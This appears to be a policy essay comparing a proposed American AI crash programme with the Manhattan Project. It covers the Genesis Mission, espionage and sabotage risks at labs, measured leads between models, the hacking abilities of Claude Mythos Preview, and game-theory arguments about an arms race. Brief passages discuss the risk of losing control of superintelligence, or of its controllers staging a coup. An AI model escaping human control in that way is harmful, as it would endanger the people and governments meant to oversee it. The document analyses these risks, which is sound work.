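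The order tells the department to connect government supercomputers, AI models, laboratory equipment and scientific datasets in one platform. Researchers would use it to train specialised models, test hypotheses and automate experiments. The order does not propose to build AGI. The Department of Energy (2026) says the goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

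The Department of Energy has since begun to call this work "Super Intelligence (SI)" for science. Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (February 2026) quoted an official description of a platform connecting supercomputers, experimental facilities, "AI systems" and datasets. The department's current web page lists the same four components but replaces "AI systems" with "SI systems". This looks like a new label for the same programme, not a decision to build superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

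The order called for at least 20 scientific challenges, and the department published 26, including commercial fusion, chip design and critical minerals. By July 2026 the White House had added others from across the government. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) mentions the causes of chronic disease, the power grid, the detection of biological threats and faster design of weapons. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants the department to choose challenges with measurable outcomes. Its *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* also urges Congress to demand concrete goals and then support the programme.

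The order gave the department 270 days, until late August 2026, to try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge. After several delays, the department showed the platform at a summit in July, in a pre-recorded video that disappointed some of the audience. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reports that users get supercomputer time, laboratory data, and a choice of commercial AI models that they don't have to buy separately, all through one login. An official at Oak Ridge, where the wartime project enriched its uranium, said that the single login had been difficult both technically and administratively.

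The Department of Energy had chosen 297 Genesis Mission projects by October (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The largest award in the July round was $60 million over three years, to build nuclear facilities faster and more cheaply. In October the department announced another $159 million for the larger teams (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026). The Manhattan Project also funded many approaches at once, but they were different routes to the same bomb. The Genesis projects have different goals, so a fusion team cannot take the place of a minerals team that fails.

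Funding has been the Genesis Mission's main difficulty. The executive order that launched it set no budget, as Scientific American noted, and followed large cuts to federal research grants. For 2027 the White House requested $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. As of late November, Congress had not passed a budget for it. Vannevar Bush had avoided this problem by keeping the atomic bomb project's early budget away from Congress.

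About 15 federal agencies have also committed more than $5 billion to the programme, though it is unclear how much of this is new money. Companies have committed $2.5 billion, including computing time and access to their models. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, told Wilkinson that it was "limited by funding". He has rejected reports that his office is diverting money from other research (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

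The table compares the two programmes. The Genesis share of GDP assumes an American economy of about $30 trillion.

| | Manhattan Project | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | One weapon | 26 challenges at first, more since |
| Share of GDP | About 0.4% at its peak | About 0.004%, had Congress granted the $1.2 billion |
| Secrecy | Hidden from the public and most of Congress | Public, with security rules for sensitive data |
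| Command | One general | The energy secretary, with the president's science adviser coordinating the agencies |
| Deadline | As soon as possible; first test 34 months after Groves took charge | First demonstration in 270 days; main goal within ten years |
| Owner of the result | The government | Left to policies the energy secretary must write |

Even if the agencies spent all $5 billion in one year, that would be less than 0.02 per cent of GDP, about a twenty-fourth of the Manhattan Project's wartime peak. The department wants to help prepare 100,000 scientists and technicians over ten years, while the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at once.

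*Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026) reports that the department's supercomputers can together perform more than 4 zettaFLOPs, or 4,000 billion billion calculations a second, using about 230 megawatts of electricity. The figure is for the low-precision calculations that suit AI. Many research groups must share these machines. Advocates of a national superintelligence project want a single data centre that would use about four times as much power.

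### Gladstone AI's design

The most detailed public design for such a project is *America's Superintelligence Project*, by Harris and Harris (2025) of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI and national security. They spent a year on it, interviewing more than 100 people, including lab researchers, former special forces operators, data-centre builders and constitutional lawyers. They concentrate on the problems, above all espionage and sabotage, that the project would have to solve whether the government nationalised the labs, hired them as contractors or supported them from a distance. They do not choose between these arrangements.

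Harris and Harris think the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier labs. Insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights, and one researcher repeated a joke that his lab was the leading Chinese AI lab because of all the spying. American agencies cannot lawfully spy on American companies, so Beijing may sometimes know more about a lab's progress than Washington does. Harris and Harris therefore think the United States has no lead until it secures the labs. They describe a scenario in which China waits until an American lab is close to superintelligence, steals what it needs, sabotages the lab's remaining work and has its own companies finish building the system.

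Improving security takes time, which a company's competitors can use to get ahead. A former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company's leaders understood the danger but expected only mild punishment for weak security, whereas they would lose the race if they fell behind. If he is right, warnings alone will not improve security much.

In November 2024 the two men toured a large AI data centre with former special forces operators, who thought a $20,000 to $30,000 attack could disable a $2 billion facility. The centre's head of security expected repairs to take at least six months. Simple additions to the building would stop the cheapest version of the attack. The supply chain is harder to fix. Many transformers and other electrical components come from China, and one Taiwanese company makes 70 per cent of the small controllers that monitor servers and keep running when the servers are off.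 Moving this production to the United States would take years.

Their main proposals are:

- A new data centre, possibly drawing a gigawatt, with security designed in from the start.
- Computers and stored weights on a completely isolated network, with regular inspections of every device.
- Small prototypes, even a group of eight chips, for experts to attack before anyone builds the full system.
- American or allied production of critical components.
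- Intelligence operations to disrupt rival projects, with new AI capabilities put to use as they appear.
- A chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, so that no person or small group could use the technology unchecked.

Harris and Harris accept that perfect security is impossible. They would settle for being able to identify an attacker, so that the threat of retaliation is credible. They also favour prototypes, whereas the Manhattan Project skipped most of its pilot plants to save time. A bomb has no behaviour of its own to control, but Harris and Harris warn that superintelligence may be uncontrollable. They want the project to judge its methods of control before it decides which capabilities to build.

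Some of the evidence is hard to check because the published version leaves out the details of the attacks, for good reason, and many of its sources are anonymous. Public cases of Chinese spying on American technology companies, including one in which a former Google engineer took AI trade secrets, make the general warning believable. The much stronger claim that states regularly steal the weights of leading models depends on what insiders told the authors.

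### Does China have a crash programme?

People who argue for an American project often assume that China has one or soon will. Harris and Harris point to a Chinese announcement of 1 trillion yuan for AI infrastructure, made within days of the Stargate announcement in January 2025. The sum was about $137 billion at market exchange rates, or $275 billion after adjusting for lower Chinese prices. They think the announcement could be the first decisive move towards a coordinated national strategy for superintelligence.

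That reading is possible, but money for infrastructure could equally support many competing companies. The Manhattan Project had a director, a single product and factories that made nothing else, and none of these appears in the announcement. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through industry, research and public services, which is closer to the Genesis Mission than to a race for AGI. A secret programme could still exist, as the Manhattan Project was unknown to the public until Hiroshima, but a modern equivalent would need huge amounts of electricity and chips, which are hard to hide.

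### Should the government centralise AI?

Supporters of a national project make three main arguments, about security, scale and command. On security, they argue that only a government can protect the work from another government. A government can vet staff, isolate networks, use its intelligence services, and make every lab bear the cost of security at the same time.

The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for keeping an AI project secret. It had army guards, censorship and strict rules about who could know what, and the Soviet Union still obtained the design of the bomb. A single project would also give spies and saboteurs a single target. If a cheap attack can disable a data centre for six months, a country with all its best chips in one place could lose more than one with its chips spread across five competing labs.

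Staff nationality is another difficulty. Harris and Harris worry that a large share of researchers in American labs are Chinese nationals, whom Beijing can pressure through their families. But excluding them could slow the project badly. The Manhattan Project depended on refugees from Europe. Klaus Fuchs, its most damaging spy, was one of them, but two other spies, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, were born in New York.

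The argument from scale is that one organisation could train larger models than several rivals who divide the chips between them. According to *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025), spending 0.4 per cent of GDP, as the Manhattan Project did at its peak, would be about $100 billion a year today. That is less than the average annual cost of Stargate as first announced, and less than a third of the AI infrastructure spending S&P Global counted in 2025. Only the government could pay for the factories in 1942, but companies now spend more than a project on the wartime scale would, so a national project would help mostly by combining their chips. Epoch AI estimates that this would gain about a year, which is useful in a close race but much shorter than the American lead in 1945.

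The third argument is that a technology this powerful should have a lawful chain of command. At present the unelected leaders of a few companies decide what to build. A government project would, in principle, be accountable to the president and Congress. But Harris and Harris admit that the usual checks and balances were not designed for superintelligence, and moving control from several companies to one government concentrates it further.

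Matt Chessen, a former diplomat at the research institute RAND, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, argue that democracy depends on spreading power and that a secret military project would make people distrust AI. This is one of their main objections to an AI Manhattan Project. They compare AI to nuclear energy, which they say has killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years but lost public support through its association with weapons and fear of radiation. Reactor accidents abroad must also have played a part, so they probably put too much blame on the bomb.

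They also think a race in construction might favour China, which planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and adds electricity generation five times as fast as the United States. American export controls make advanced chips harder for China to get, but it can use more of its older chips and use them more efficiently. Unlike a bomb, AGI would have many uses, so a country would benefit most by getting it to hospitals, schools, businesses and the armed forces. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal adds that a government that oversteps in its dealings with the labs would slow innovation and weaken foreign trust in American technology.

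Chessen and Martell propose instead a public, civilian-run Apollo programme for AGI. It would pay for education, safety research, shared data, new power plants and technical approaches that companies neglect, and it would use diplomacy to avoid a militarised race. Apollo is an odd model for this because it had a single goal, landing astronauts on the Moon, and anyone could tell when it had been met. A programme with so many aims would be more like the federal energy research that followed the 1973 oil crisis, which was less successful than Apollo.

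Harris and Harris's criticism is more persuasive than the alternative they propose. Much of what they want does not require centralisation. They say the government could start on many of their recommendations without a full national project. Secure buildings and trusted components would be just as useful to competing companies.

### RAND's strategy of keeping options open

In September 2026, RAND published a strategy for a government that does not know how AI will develop. In the newsletter *Import AI 473*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) summarises the seven possible approaches RAND describes.

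- **Dominance:** the United States leads AI development and suppresses its rivals' work.
- **Co-development:** a group of countries that includes China builds safe superintelligence together.
- **Preparedness:** governments and companies rely on voluntary commitments, outside testing and the ability to recover from accidents.
- **Moratorium:** all countries stop development above a certain level and verify that the others have stopped.
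- **Deterrence:** the United States stops its own most advanced work and prevents foreign programmes, destroying them if necessary.
- **Continuity of society:** if everything else fails, protected settlements keep some people alive and free.
- **Acceleration:** the government leaves safety to markets and competition.

A Manhattan Project for AGI fits best with a strategy of dominance. According to RAND, acting alone may make sense if one country can gain a decisive advantage and the United States can keep it. If the technology spreads too easily, nobody can use it to dictate terms. The other uncertainties are how soon AI becomes too dangerous, whether people can live safely alongside it, whether countries can agree to hold back, and whether technology controls can stop countries that refuse.

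RAND's recommendation, "Freedom of Action", is that the government spend money now on measures that would help under several of the seven approaches. These include safety research, better knowledge of AI systems at home and abroad, technology to verify agreements, modernised security agencies and emergency plans. Clark thinks current American policy is mostly acceleration, and compares it to improving a car's engine while neglecting its brakes. Another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also puts avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race.

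A government that waits in order to keep its options open can lose some of them. If a secure data centre takes years to build, a government that waits for proof that AGI is near will not have one in time. Harris and Harris make this argument for starting immediately, and RAND could accept much of it, since a secure data centre would be useful under several strategies. Merging the labs, however, would be hard to undo and would make little sense if a decisive lead turned out to be impossible.

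RAND has also tested how people might make this choice under pressure. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which participants advised an imaginary president. In the scenario, China began a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, and then an American company announced that it had reached AGI and asked for government support. Participants who thought that being first would bring a large advantage wanted more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Participants wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether the company's lead would last.

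## What leads AI labs have actually held

Since early 2024, no released AI model has stayed the best in the world for much more than three months. Between 2023 and 2025, Chinese models were on average seven months behind American ones. These leads are much shorter than the four years when only the United States had the atomic bomb. A lead of a few months could still be decisive if AI took over AI research, so it also matters how much of that research AI already does.

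### The gap between the top labs

The usual measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score. Epoch estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so a model gets more credit for passing tests that other models fail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a one-point lead equals a little under four weeks of progress.

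OpenAI's GPT-4 was far ahead of every other model when it came out, and it held the top score for about a year from March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and that the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 has had the longest stay since GPT-4's, at just over three months.

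Some of those 17 changes may have been ties. Seven weeks of progress adds about two points, which is less than the margin of error on a single score. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, scores 161 in Epoch AI's data, with an uncertainty range of 158 to 170. The count also treats every model separately, so when a lab replaces its own top model with a better one, one stay at the top ends and another begins, even though the lab keeps the lead.

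### Chinese and open-weight models

The gap between American and Chinese models overlaps with the gap between closed and open-weight ones, because the leading Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models. Epoch AI measures both gaps with its index, which *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) also uses. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a newer comparison of hacking skills. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested hacking skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In July 2026 the Beijing startup Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and the blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated how far it was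 behind the US frontier.

| Model or group | Ability | Period | Months behind | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Chinese models | General | 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | April 2026 | 8 | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | General | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |
| Open-weight models | General | January to May 2026 | 4 | Edwards and Emberson |
| Open-weight models | Hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 | AISI |
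| Open-weight models | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind the American leaders. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and included two whose questions are not public. V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100 on a published mathematics contest, but on CAISI's unpublished software test they scored 44 and 78 per cent. Overall, if V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

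*How far behind are open models?* found that, across 17 tests, open-weight models were eight to ten months behind closed ones on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones. Developers can train their models to do well on public tests, and the answers can end up in the training data by accident, so the private-test figures are probably more accurate.

The measured gap also depends on what counts as catching up. For each day, Edwards and Emberson take the best open-weight model and find the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, so a plausible tie counts as catching up. If they require the open-weight model to score higher, the gap grows from four months to six. They also find that open-weight models trail by eight points on average, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

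All of these figures measure how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. For a lab with a lead, it matters more how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. scaling01 put Kimi K3 about five months behind by the first measure, but expected Chinese models to need eight and a half to eleven months to match the best American model of April 2026. That forecast depends on trend lines fitted to a small number of models.

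Kimi K3 shows how much estimates of a lead can vary even for a single model. It beat the newest American models at building web pages, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the gap had gone. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute also wrote that China had caught up. scaling01 found a gap of about six weeks on an index weighted towards coding and office work.

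Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. It never took control through any of them, while the best American models succeeded on 20 on average. Kimi K3 had caught up in some kinds of commercial work but was well behind in hacking, which has the most obvious military use.

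### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented lead since GPT-4 was in hacking. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. It could also combine several flaws into one attack.

IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes how Anthropic gave only a few major technology companies access to the model, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. The programme, called Project Glasswing, included Amazon's cloud business, Mozilla, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

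Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and drew a trend line through the scores of models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90 per cent range of three to thirteen months. The trend would have reached that level in about November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out sixteen days after Mythos Preview was announced, was two to three months ahead of the line.

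The seven-month figure mostly describes exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. It is less clear that Mythos Preview was a large advance at finding flaws. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. But Project Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search for flaws, and older models might have found many of them with as much funding.

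The software library curl is a small check on this, because its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Mythos Preview's partners were more impressed. Palo Alto Networks, for example, said frontier models, including Mythos Preview, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

When did rivals match it? The answer depends on the skill:

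- **General ability.** OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, with a score of 161 on Epoch's index. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would also score 161. On this measure, the public lead lasted sixteen days.
- **Writing exploits.** GPT-5.5 matched an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which led some people to conclude that the two were equal. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much better, and OpenAI had not matched it by June.
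- **Attacking a whole network.** AISI has a simulated company network that would take a human expert about twenty hours to break into. By late July, four closed models on public release had completed the attack, the best of them in seven attempts out of ten. Kimi K3 had done it once in ten.

The lead over other American labs therefore lasted somewhere between two weeks and several months. Anthropic also voluntarily gave up some of its exclusivity. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, it released Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards against misuse and almost the same general score as Mythos Preview.

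The episode is also one of the few in which a lab could have tried to turn a lead into power. Anthropic helped software companies fix the flaws, and each repair made the model less useful for attacking that software. A spy agency with the same model might have kept the flaws secret and used them. Less capable models can also be dangerous. In October, researchers at Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, could turn Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 per attack.

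### Two labs refute the same hypothesis

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each showed that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture in computer science, was false. The conjecture is about 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the task is to find out whether any combination of true and false values for a set of variables satisfies every condition on a list. Each condition can be satisfied in up to three ways. Trying every combination doubles the work with each extra variable. The hypothesis was that even the best method would need exponential time, so the work would keep multiplying as variables were added.

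OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October, with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic posted its own, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). In this notation, the exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables, n. One of Anthropic's internal models had found the central algorithm with no human input on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release, so it cannot have used OpenAI's paper.

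This suggests that the two labs' unreleased models were close in mathematical ability. One coincidence is weak evidence, though, because labs tend to try their models on the same famous problems and a near-tie attracts attention. The aftermath is more informative about how long such a lead can last. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. A lab that publishes a discovery gets the credit but soon loses any advantage of being the only one to understand it.

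### How rivals catch up

A lab that is behind has an easier task than the leader because it knows the goal is reachable and roughly which approach works. scaling01 gives this as one possible reason why two Chinese labs have recently improved faster than the American leaders on a popular index, despite having less compute. Published papers and open weights save them more work. The Soviet bomb programme learned similar things from Hiroshima and the Smyth Report.

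Staff who change employers also take ideas with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it is now one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. Although researchers cannot memorise a model's weights, they can remember which expensive experiments failed, so their new employer does not have to repeat them.

A rival could catch up even faster with stolen or leaked weights. In February 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA models with approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. Harris and Harris heard from insiders that foreign states regularly steal weights from American labs. The measured gaps are some evidence against this, because Chinese companies with working copies of the best American models would probably have products less than half a year behind. The Chinese government could, however, be keeping stolen copies for itself.

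Rivals can also learn from a model without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Google has long complained about this, and Fast Company Middle East reports that one actor allegedly prompted Google's Gemini model more than 100,000 times. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

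Kimi K3's test results fit the accusation of distillation but do not prove it. Distillation works best on skills the stronger model shows freely, such as ordinary coding. Public versions of the American models have safeguards that limit their help with attacks, so a model trained on their answers would learn much less about hacking. But Moonshot may simply have focused on the tasks customers want. Anthropic says it has traced several distillation campaigns to Chinese labs, but nobody has established how much they contribute to Chinese progress.

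A lab could stop rivals from distilling its best model into their own by keeping it to itself, but it would then lose the sales that help pay for its next model. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion and attribute its growth to coding and similar work. They think Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can now do many of the same tasks.

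### Money and computing power

The largest American advantage is compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent more than Anthropic. Labs use compute for experiments as well as for the final training run, so a lab with little of it can test fewer ideas.

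The difference in capital is similar. Moonshot raised $2 billion in May 2026 and had annual recurring revenue of a little over $200 million, according to a statement that Gordon (2026) quotes in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*. That revenue is about one three-hundredth of Anthropic's. Private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

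Private investment 23 times as large has bought a lead of only about half a year. That figure leaves out the Chinese government's spending, so the real difference is smaller. Even so, this suggests that followers get much of the benefit of the leaders' spending without paying for it. However, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

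A gap in months also leaves out how widely each side can use its models. With ten times the chips, a country could run about ten times as many copies of an equally good model. That would be a large advantage in a war or a research race, even if the other side's best model were only a few weeks behind. The followers' lower prices partly offset this advantage. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over a dollar with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the DeepSeek model also got less far.

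American private investment in AI is nearly 1 per cent of GDP, assuming a $30 trillion economy. The Manhattan Project took about 0.4 per cent at its peak. OpenAI alone is now approaching the Manhattan Project's peak share. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). This implies costs of about $21 billion for the quarter, or $84 billion at an annual rate, a little under 0.3 per cent of GDP.

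Unlike the wartime project, OpenAI has at least two competitors, Anthropic and Google, that can also afford something like a crash programme.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

Comparisons of released models leave out the models that labs use only internally. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview starting on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it. Edwards and Emberson warn that their estimate of the gap is too low if closed labs have better models that they haven't released.

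scaling01 suspects that this explains much of Kimi K3's apparent success. On this view, American labs had stronger models in the summer of 2026 but delayed them, because they did not know what the government would allow. Longer safety testing may add another month to the difference. Both points are plausible, but Chinese labs could have unreleased models too.

Secrecy lengthens a lead most if the lab can use the hidden model to build the next one.

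### Is AI speeding up AI research?

For a lead to compound, AI has to speed up its owner's research more than everyone else's. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, did better than the trend, but Google attributed this to extra compute and organisational investment. These details come from Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

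A few weeks later, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported the interview, published on 29 November, in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements could be true. AI might be doing a lot of useful work while the remaining problems get harder, so overall progress stays at its old pace. The lab may also have changed between the period the report covers and the interview. But the October report deserves more weight for now, because it compared progress with a measured trend, and an executive talking about faster product releases has a reason to be enthusiastic.

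The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sees more acceleration. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, all the authors expected that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab. If that is right and other labs have no similar gain, a small lead could grow. Google DeepMind's figures suggest that the effect had not reached every leading lab by October.

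Public test scores do not clearly show whether one lab is pulling ahead. According to Epoch AI, the best scores have risen in a straight line since September 2024, with no sign of a general acceleration. By scaling01's estimate, Anthropic has improved fastest, at 25 points a year compared with OpenAI's 14. But without Mythos Preview, whose score is an estimate, Anthropic's rate falls to 18, so that one model accounts for much of the difference.

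There is also some evidence that the tools of AI research spread quickly, which would make it harder for a small lead to grow. Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level programs that make experiments run fast on AI chips, and Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights eleven days after announcing the model.

### What a government can take away

A government can also stop a lab from using its lead. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The withdrawal lasted nineteen days, a serious loss when the typical model stays at the top for seven weeks. OpenAI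 also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Officials have much less power over open-weight models, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary system for reviewing new models so far does not cover open-weight models. American controls may therefore delay the leading closed labs but not their open-weight competitors, many of which are Chinese.

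The Pentagon has used a different power against Anthropic. The company asked for assurances that the armed forces would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that could endanger military systems. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

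In September, however, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The Manhattan Project's scientists had no comparable control over the bomb once they delivered it to the army. An AI lab keeps running and updating its model, so the lab and the government can continue to argue over who controls the model long after it is built.

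## The objection that rivals would not let one project win

A government that took over the leading AI project would still risk an attack from other governments if they believed the project was about to give it power over them. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this risk follows from the same assumptions that people use to justify a race. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published three months later, proposes using the threat of attack to hold every side back.

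### How the case for a race undermines itself

Katzke and Futerman accept the premises of the case for racing and ask what else would follow from them. They do not try to predict how AI will develop.

1. The first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. Its power would have to jump quickly, because otherwise rivals would keep up, and it would have to be able to neutralise an enemy's nuclear weapons.
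2. Governments know this, behave rationally and care most about their own survival. If they did not, they would have no reason to race.
3. A nuclear-armed rival would therefore see another state's project as a threat to its existence.
4. Once the project had succeeded, the rival could no longer deter its owner, so it would have to act earlier or not at all.
5. The rival might then prefer a limited attack, perhaps with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, even at the risk of a larger war.

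Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a state could race without a serious risk of war, and reject all three. The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The leader might hide its progress, but its data centres, electricity use and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or the rival might expect to win, but that would require a race so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

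They dismiss the first possibility too quickly. A government may race because it does not know that its rival isn't racing, as the United States did against Germany. China could also be a rival that isn't racing. In a post on the forum LessWrong, based on work at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz found that the Chinese Communist Party seems mostly interested in specific applications of AI. An American crash programme might then prompt China to start racing.

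Even if the project escaped attack, the state that built it would face two more dangers. The first is that it could lose control of the system, and a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would then be just as dangerous to its builder. The necessary jump in power would also leave little time to develop methods of control. The second is that, if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge could use it against their own country, which would make a coup much easier. An American victory might therefore end the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

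Katzke and Futerman argue that the risk of losing control is higher if superintelligence is decisive than if it is not. Their argument is convincing, but it does not show that the risk is high, and they take no position on how likely a loss of control is.

The race could also end badly if the first premise is false. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed to impose the governments it wanted. If superintelligence gave the United States only that kind of superiority over China, the two countries might end up in a standoff like the Cold War, with more dangerous weapons and no winner.

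### Two models of the race

Supporters of a race often say that restraint would be better for everyone, but that no country can safely hold back because the others will race anyway. This would be true in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would most like to race while the other holds back. Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would most like both to hold back. Even a state that raced alone would risk an attack, a loss of control or a coup.

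The table shows how much each outcome is worth to one side, on an invented scale where 4 is best. The other side's values mirror these.

| Model | Own choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Trust dilemma | Restrain | 4 | 1 |
| Trust dilemma | Race | 3 | 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Restrain | 3 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | 4 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing scores one point more than restraint whatever the rival does. In the trust dilemma, the better choice depends on what the rival does. If p is the probability that the rival restrains, restraint scores 4p + (1 − p) on average and racing scores 3p + 2(1 − p). These are equal when p is one half, so restraint is the better choice when the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to restrain.

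Katzke and Futerman value mutual restraint much more highly, giving it 10 points, against 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. (The 2 and the 0 seem to be swapped in their printed table.) With these values, restraint is the better choice once the rival is about 11 per cent likely to restrain itself. This is why they think inspections would not have to be perfect.

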